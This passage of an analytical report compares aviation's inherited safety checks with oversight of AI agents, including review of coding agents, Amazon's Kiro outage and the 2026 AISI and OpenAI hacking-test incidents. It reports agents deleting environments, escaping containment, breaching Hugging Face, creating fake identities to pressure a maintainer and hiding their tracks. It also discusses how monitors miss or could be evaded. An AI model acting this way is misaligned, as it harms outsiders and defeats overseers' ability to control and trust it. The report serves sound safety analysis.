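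But reverts are a weak measure of what reviewers miss. Somebody will revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo all of it instead of repairing it. If fewer people read the code, fewer may notice its faults. The revert rate also leaves out security holes that nobody has exploited yet and working code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that it misses defects, outages and maintenance problems. Their results come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on reviewers.

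The company measured success by merged pull requests, a measure that improved throughout and did not show that human review was declining. It is still unclear whether this was an unnoticed failure, because nobody inserted known faults to test whether the new mix of reviewers would catch them.

### How developers review an agent's work

A developer who quickly approves a coding agent's work may have begun overseeing it before the agent started. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Before the agent started, developers wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and broke the task into small pieces that were easier to check. Most of them rarely watched the agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such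 as a run that took unusually long.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that experienced users actively monitor their agents. The difference may come from the tasks, because these developers mostly assigned short jobs and could wait for the result. Another possible explanation is that users who interrupt are often reacting to a delay rather than following the agent's steps.

Reviewing the finished code took the most effort. Developers found it harder to read than their own, and after asking the agent to fix one thing, they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line. Others took shortcuts by treating the agreed plan as a description of what the agent had actually done, accepting passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the changes for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, developers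 tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Each shortcut is reasonable for someone with limited time, but each can miss problems. The agent may depart from its plan. Tests cover only what their author thought of, and sometimes the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Nolan reports a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a well-known coding test. Today's agents are better than the ones in that study, but a passing test still shows only that the code does what the test checks. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans therefore seems less reassuring, because some users who examine the plan carefully then rely on it when they should be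 examining the code.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. The study can show that these shortcuts exist but not how common they are. Passi worked on both this study and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two are not independent.

### The Amazon outages

Amazon pushed its engineers to use AI coding tools and then had several outages that the press linked to those tools. Amazon disputes most of this link.

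The first case is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees told the newspaper that it was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

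Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only the service customers use to analyse their costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event "entirely false". It also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

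The two accounts of the December event differ more on the cause than on what happened. Amazon accepts that someone was using an AI tool but calls this a coincidence, since the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool or with a command typed by hand. Amazon is right about the permissions, but an engineer who types a command to delete an environment has at least thought of deleting it, whereas one who gives an agent a task may not have considered the possibility. The default prompt was supposed to make the engineer consider it, but it did not prevent the outage.

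The second case is Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). During one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a *Financial Times* report carried by Ars Technica, describes a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note cited a "trend of incidents" in recent months, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Nolan, citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by their junior and mid-level colleagues.

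Amazon denied this as well. It said the incidents were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that it had not introduced a new approval rule for engineers who use AI, and that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first claims.

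The draft note suggests that some people inside Amazon saw a pattern, but a draft is weaker evidence than an investigation, and its authors may have removed the phrase because it was wrong. Nolan also quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", but one engineer's impression cannot establish how such a large company works. Neither case has had anything like the public investigation that follows an airliner crash.

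If Amazon's account of the March incident is right, stricter code review would not have helped, because the mistake was in the advice an engineer followed and not in AI-written code. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a second person now checks the kind of command that Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the time. Amazon's reviewers may do much better because they know their own systems and have more to lose, but Amazon's statements do not include how many dangerous changes they catch.

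## Testing new models under conditions chosen for weaker ones: the incidents of 2026

Before a company releases a new model, its own staff or a government institute runs capability evaluations to find out how much damage the model could do in the wrong hands. In July 2026, agents in two separate hacking tests went beyond their tasks and targeted real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one test, and the AI company OpenAI ran the other. Both tests relied on a procedure that testers had developed for much less capable models.

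### Why testers switch the safeguards off

In a typical hacking test, an agent gets a practice target, such as a simulated company network, and has to find a protected piece of data. The models that companies sell come with classifiers that block this kind of work. Testers turn the classifiers off because otherwise a low score could simply mean that the classifiers had worked, and a criminal who got around them would have a far more capable tool than the score suggested. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists avoiding such underestimates among the commitments that AI companies' safety policies share.

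Some testers also give the agent internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agent may need to download tools. After the run, they read its record, which contains the agent's commands and often its written reasoning.

This was sensible for weaker models. An agent that lost track of its task after a few steps could hardly complete the exercise, let alone carry out a plan against someone outside the exercise. Testers could wait to read the record because little was likely to go wrong in the meantime. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also tied precautions to a model's abilities, requiring safeguards during development only for a model that had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of dangerous capability.

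The same test conditions can be safe with one model and dangerous with the next. Suppose an agent acts against an outsider in one run in 10,000. In 122 runs, a tester has about a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one such action. If the tester switches to a newer model that does this in one run in 100, and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 71 percent (1 − 0.99¹²²). A clean record with the older model therefore does not show that the conditions are safe for the newer one.

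### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of seven models, meant to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

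On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious pull request, or proposed code change, to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July.

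Staff then searched the records of all 122 runs, using automated tools and expert review. Most runs had gone as intended, but in 10 runs agents had taken a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
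| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. These rates are unreliable because the runs influenced one another. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. The other five models never went out of bounds, but that doesn't show they were safe. A model that misbehaved in one run in 20 would still have about a 10 percent chance (0.95⁴⁴) of not misbehaving in any of 44 runs.

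In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent deceived people without being instructed to. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

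Strangers who had not agreed to take part in this government test prevented its worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the code despite pressure from the fake accounts. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. Code review worked here, but one success is little evidence of its miss rate.

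### A judgement of risk that had expired

AISI's main explanation is that the agents persistently looked for a way to complete a difficult task. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. These mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agents had the instructions they needed and still went beyond the task. The instructions also did not tell agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, and it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told this.

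AISI also listed the agents' open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation. It had allowed this access so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The original judgement that internet access was acceptable may well have been correct, but it applied only to agents no more capable than those available at the time. If nobody records that limit, the arrival of a stronger model doesn't prompt anyone to review the decision. AISI could have done better, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and had kept the older arrangement only in its cyber ranges.

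The failure went unnoticed for about three days. The evaluation could still measure whether agents solved the challenge, but it was not designed to detect what else they were doing. An ordinary security alarm revealed the problem. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so the apparent absence of earlier incidents is also open to question.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tested. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. This matters a great deal for deciding whether the agents were deceptive in the way a person would be, but less for deciding whether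 the test was safe, because a malicious file can do the same damage whatever its sender believed. AISI has investigated itself so far, but it intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI ran hacking tests on its agents without giving them open internet access. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report show that staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

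| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the affected service offline |
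| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own tests with the breach |

OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. This happened two weeks after the decision of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts that decision among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

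That decision may have seemed reasonable to the person on call. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computer systems, so an alert about probing can look like a sign that the test is working. Someone who also knew about the May sighting might have judged it differently. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing two days after it opened the incident, before it had worked out what the agents' behaviour implied. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its public summary says they "should have".

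OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered most of its internal coding work and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors during the investigation, knowing what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A faster alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

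In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two outside researchers, Rein and Kaufman (2026), examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), they estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring.

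OpenAI's written rules had also fallen behind its models. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, names Astra as the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. OpenAI had therefore not placed the research model behind most of the July breach at that level, where the 2025 framework required safeguards during development. Most of that framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

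After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. Testing without these protections had become far more dangerous than ordinary use, although testers had once considered it safer.

### Whether the tests did their job

AISI argues that its evaluation uncovered the kind of behaviour the institute exists to find, before more capable models came into wide use. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, agrees, calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. If the classifiers had been on and the agents had had no internet access, they might never have shown that they would deceive strangers to finish a task, and companies might then have learned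 of it from their customers.

This is a good argument for testing models without their usual safeguards, but a weak one for running the test without live monitoring. A live monitor could have recorded and stopped the agent's first attempt to contact a stranger, so AISI would have learned much the same at less risk to others. Hobbhahn also thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

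Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, AISI allowed internet access on purpose, and Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected earlier tests to the internet. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American. This is only partly right for OpenAI, whose monitoring was incomplete but did produce an alert two weeks before the breach.

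Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to saying that the agents went "rogue", because the word can hide the human decisions behind an incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. The testers chose the task, the agents' access and the monitoring, but those choices explain the attacks on computers better than the attempts to manipulate a maintainer, who was not part of the exercise.

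It is harder to argue that OpenAI's tests worked as intended, because Hugging Face was harmed in the process of OpenAI learning from them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Tests before release can also miss the behaviour altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, when some staff were given access, failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests from these failures. Limited internal use had served as a second check on the test results, but it put real systems at risk.

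### Stricter conditions since August 2026

AISI's cyber ranges used to allow internet access by default, but AISI now requires staff to justify it for each evaluation. It is building finer network controls into the ranges and adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Evaluators are to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. AISI is also adding checks that each task is described correctly and can be solved in the intended way.

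OpenAI's figures suggest that this last check matters. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test (22 percent) had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Removing every unsolved task would make the test less useful, though, because evaluators can learn little about what the next model could do from a test that current models can already complete.

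OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Axios, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. AISI's results don't directly contradict this, since the institute had switched off some of those safeguards. But Anthropic has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during its own tests.

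OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored, which may help explain why it had not done this before. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This changes the default from 27 June, when a run continued unless someone decided to stop it.

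In an early case, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff stopped the run only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This delay was five times the new limit, although the alert may not have counted as one of the most serious. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people may still take hours to decide to give that order.

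The monitors depend partly on what a model writes while it reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this text is not always an accurate account of the model's goals. According to Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), reading records has worked well so far because current agents leave plenty of evidence, but future agents may learn to hide it.

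In October OpenAI went further and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments and how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of them. This works as a seeded test of the containment, and the test can become harder as the models improve. However, an offline copy of the internet is not fully realistic, so some tests may underestimate what a model could do with full access.

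OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves between stages. In research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI first tests its behaviour and turns on the same classifiers that customers get. Each review gives someone a reason to ask whether the old precautions still suit the new model, a prompt that AISI's procedure had lacked.

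OpenAI also wants written safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Aviation safety documents have also gone out of date, as when Boeing gave MCAS more authority without revising the original safety analysis. A safety case for an AI model would need to state which abilities the model is assumed to lack, so that testers know when to write a new one.

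## What the cases share, where they differ, and the warning signs

Airlines, regulators and AI companies kept checks that had worked, and each check depended on something that was true of the older system. The table compares eight such procedures, including the one that EASA declined to extend.

| Procedure kept | Assumption behind it | What changed | What it still measured | What it missed | How the gap came to light |
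|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload test for new cockpits | A crew with enough time will understand the equipment | Pilots managed modes more and flew by hand less | How busy the crew was | Confusion about the automation | Nagoya crash, 1994 |
| Cross-checks between pilots | A colleague will notice a mistake | The autothrottle controlled the speed | Whether pilots made their callouts | A mode that three pilots overlooked | Amsterdam crash, 2009 |
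| Simulator exercises | Pilots fly by hand often, and real faults resemble the exercise | Autopilots flew nearly all of the cruise | Skill on expected faults near the ground | Surprise at high altitude | Air France 447, 2009 |
| Assumed pilot response of four seconds | A trained crew will recognise and correct the fault | MCAS could move the stabiliser four times as far | Whether the design met the rules | Slow or partial responses amid several alarms | Two 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 |
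| Naps by one pilot in cruise | One pilot can manage alone for a short time | Manufacturers proposed two and a half hours | The lone pilot's workload | Sleep, illness and unchecked errors | Study for EASA, before any airline tried it |
| Permission prompts | The user reads each command | Agents issued far more commands | Whether someone answered | 86 percent of planted dangerous commands | Seeded test, 2026 |
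| Code review | People can read as much code as people write | AI helped developers double their output | Whether someone approved the change | Unknown | Company records showed less human review |
| Capability tests without safeguards | The agent is too weak to harm outsiders | Agents could carry out long plans | Whether the agent solved the task | Attacks on real people and companies | Security alerts, 2026 |

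Four of these gaps were recognized only after a crash, and in each case another crew had already met the same problem and recovered. AISI discovered its gap because its security team noticed unusual data transfers, not because anyone was checking the test itself. Only EASA and Anthropic deliberately looked for a gap, and Anthropic looked when it had a replacement ready.

The simulator exercises and the permission prompts fit the definition of quiet failure best, because people completed the check, the results looked normal, and the check did little to protect against the dangers that mattered. The workload test fits less well, because its result was correct but regulators read too much into it. On the MAX, Boeing also withheld information that might have exposed the error. Nobody knows whether code review at the company that He and colleagues studied has become worse at catching faults.

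These cases are also a biased sample, since nearly all became well known because something went wrong. Airlines kept many other checks through the same decades, and investigators had no reason to write reports about those that kept working. Even the cross-checks that failed at Amsterdam had a better record elsewhere. In six of the seven known cases in which false altimeter readings closed a 737's throttles, the pilots intervened and landed safely. The table therefore shows how a carried-over procedure can fail, but not how often this happens.

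### Flying became safer anyway

Accidents became much rarer with each generation of aircraft, whereas they should have become more common if automation had mainly weakened oversight. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives ten-year average accident rates per million flights. A hull loss means damage beyond economic repair.

| Generation | First in service | Cockpit | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
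|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Screens and flight management computers | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Only the last two rows cover the same period, the ten years up to 2025. The older generations now fly so little that their figures end in earlier decades. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for part of the improvement.

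Even the comparison between 0.14 and 0.04 has weaknesses, though they are not enough to reverse the trend. Airbus has an interest in the result because its aircraft made 79 percent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. Airlines that buy new aircraft may also differ from those that fly old ones. The 0.04 figure excludes the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because its cause was still under investigation. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the rate. Airbus' *Accident Rates* records no fatal loss of control in a fourth-generation aircraft over the past decade, but Air France 447 crashed before that decade began.

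The trend is compatible with weaker checks, because the number of accidents depends on both how many dangerous faults occur and what share of them people miss. Suppose a cockpit used to produce 1,000 faults and the crew missed 10 percent, so 100 got through. Automation then prevents 900 of the faults, but the crew's miss rate doubles to 20 percent. Only 20 faults now get through, so flying is five times safer even though the crew is worse at catching faults. Restoring the old miss rate would halve the remaining danger.

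Some of the largest safety gains came from equipment that does not depend on pilots watching steadily. Airbus reports that crashes into terrain fell by 87 percent from the second generation of jets to the third, which added navigation displays and terrain warnings. It also reports that loss-of-control accidents fell by 91 percent from the third generation to the fourth, which added automatic protections. Terrain warnings are hard to miss, and the protections act without the pilot. Air France 447 and the MAX crashes happened when pilots had to compensate for automation that had disconnected or was counteracting their inputs.

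### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Experiments can separate the two effects because researchers can make the automation fail on purpose. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis that three of them helped to publish in 2014, covering 18 experiments. In the lumberjack effect, people with a higher degree of automation (DOA) perform better while it works and worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

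The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did and compared this ranking with the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 that every increase worsened it. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed. With more automation, people also tended to be less aware of the state of the system they were supervising (−0.29). In six experiments the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, and the two performance correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90. A user makes the same change when moving from an assistant that explains an error message to an agent that decides which command to run.

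In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Four of the 18 experiments used other participants and showed little sign of the trade-off, but only one of those four measured recovery from a failure, so they were weak evidence either way. They also doubted that a single scale of automation describes real equipment. Several airlines had tried to define fixed levels for their pilots and given up, because a crew can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director in many ways.

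In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear plant crews in a full simulator. They found that the crews' awareness improved with more automation, and they observed no effect on how the crews handled failures.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant, a broken valve, rather than a failure of the automation. The automation, which helped operators carry out test procedures, worked throughout. An aid that keeps working may well help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

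The point about the valve is convincing and matters for overseers of AI. A developer whose agent helps find a bug is in the position of the nuclear crews, while one whose agent is about to delete the wrong database is in the position of the pilots at Amsterdam, whose automation had itself gone wrong. But the laboratory results do not settle what happens to experienced professionals in the pilots' position, and Wickens and colleagues also call the question open.

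### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An autopilot does not plan ways around its crew. The autothrottle at Amsterdam would have closed the throttles on any approach with the same false reading. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) states that conventional automation does exactly what its programmers specified as long as its inputs are stable, and that a specialist can explain every step. It also states that no AI system in civil aviation yet takes the initiative, changes priorities and negotiates with the people it works with. Aviation therefore has little experience with systems as independent as today's coding agents.

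A coding agent that meets an obstacle often looks for another way to finish the task, which is usually what the user wants. But in AISI's tests, one agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American reported that the institute considered this sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person.

A low miss rate is less reassuring when an agent keeps trying. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's seeded test. If an agent tried three different commands to get the same harmful result, and the chance of blocking each was independent, at least one would get through about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.89³). Attempts at the same goal tend to resemble one another, so the real figure would probably be lower. But an agent that could predict what the check misses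 might get through much more often. Pilots have never had to watch a machine that might choose its errors to avoid being caught.

AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. The first known precursor to the Nagoya crash came nine years before it, and the design stayed similar enough for the early incidents to remain relevant. AI companies replace their models within months, so a miss rate measured in spring may describe a model that few people still use in autumn. The speed also helps, because a company can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas China Airlines took about four months to modify six aircraft even under orders.

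Aviation has clearer requirements for its overseers than AI does. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same aircraft type within the past 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. They also take an operating test every year. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but does not specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

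Pilots who report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System are immune from prosecution, with a few exceptions, and government investigators publish long reports on crashes, with data from flight recorders. Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the organisations involved and from the press, so an analyst comparing the two fields has to rely on company statements for much of the AI evidence.

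Testing is easier with AI than in aviation. Trajectory Labs put AI models through 72 attack scenarios ten times each, but no airline can surprise the same crew ten times with the same fault. Anthropic needed 1,053 testers to measure what people miss, but it can run the same commands through its automated check after every update at little cost. An AI company could collect in a week the data that took aviation decades, so it has less excuse for not knowing a check's miss rate. Companies can also automate part of the oversight. Anthropic reports that its check stopped an internal agent from shutting down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of unfinished training.

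### The case for adapting old checks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defends step-by-step adaptation. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. The paper assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If so, each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last, and developers can find where their precautions are starting to fail and fix them in time, for example by strengthening a sandbox before models can escape from it. They would not need precautions today that hold against an arbitrarily capable system.

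The assumption allows for surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises should be rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and each should affect only a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

The evidence comes partly from the history of technology, in which large jumps are rare, and partly from tests of language models. Researchers have predicted average scores on broad sets of tasks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but the DeepMind researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct. Two examples, from GPT-3 and GPT-4, each involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power.

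Most of this evidence concerns models' capabilities, but the incidents of July 2026 also depended on which actions the models chose. AISI could not have predicted from a smooth curve of test scores when an agent would first try to manipulate a stranger. The DeepMind researchers also acknowledge that users sometimes discover a technique that makes a released model more capable than it was during safety testing.

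The assumption does not imply slow progress either, because it relates ability to computing and research effort rather than to time. If AI speeds up research, progress can be smooth and still become very fast. The DeepMind researchers consider this plausible but do not predict it, and they conclude that safety work would then need help from AI too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap grows whenever AI's abilities increase faster than people's capacity to control them, even without a sudden jump, but a growing gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

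How much this matters depends on how often people review their checks. Suppose the length of the tasks agents can handle doubles every four months, and a company reviews its oversight once a year. By the next review, the tasks are eight times as long. If the doubling time falls to two months, they are 64 times as long, even though progress is smooth in both cases. A company that reviewed its checks at every doubling would never face tasks more than twice as long as those at its last review.

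The cockpit record supports the first half of DeepMind's argument better than the second. Automation advanced gradually, and warnings usually preceded the accidents, sometimes by years. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators therefore had time to react, but they often just repaired a part or issued a recommendation and left the check unchanged. Smooth progress gives people a chance to notice that a procedure is failing, but they still have to test the procedure.

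### What overseeing does to the overseer

The argument for gradual adaptation depends on people remaining about as good at checking as they were. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that they do not, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Long sessions of approving an agent's work wear out people's attention, and leaving the work to the agent takes away the practice that kept their judgement sharp. The agents improve in the meantime, so the rare decision that needs a person goes to someone less and less prepared for it.

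Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that has no equivalent in Bainbridge's paper. Companies often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries and simple-looking plans without reading closely, training may reward the model for producing more of them, which makes careful reading even less likely. They present this loop in a position paper as a risk to watch for and have not shown that it is happening. Passi, a co-author, also worked on *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interviews with 17 developers.

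The best direct evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after the centres introduced it. Differences in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. The study is still more directly relevant than most research on AI and thinking, because it measured the checking skill itself in working professionals.

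Developers who use coding agents may stay good at judging plans but over time get worse at judging the steps they are asked to approve, because they get less practice at deciding those steps themselves. Anthropic estimates that people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, such as what to build, but only about 20 percent of the decisions on how to carry out the plan, such as which commands to run. Users have to judge these same commands when they respond to permission prompts.

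Whether the loss matters depends partly on how good the replacement is. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. With a better checker, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so the organisation maintains less of it.

| In Gan and Gan's illustration | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
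| Errors caught when it first becomes unavailable | 75.0% | 21.5% |

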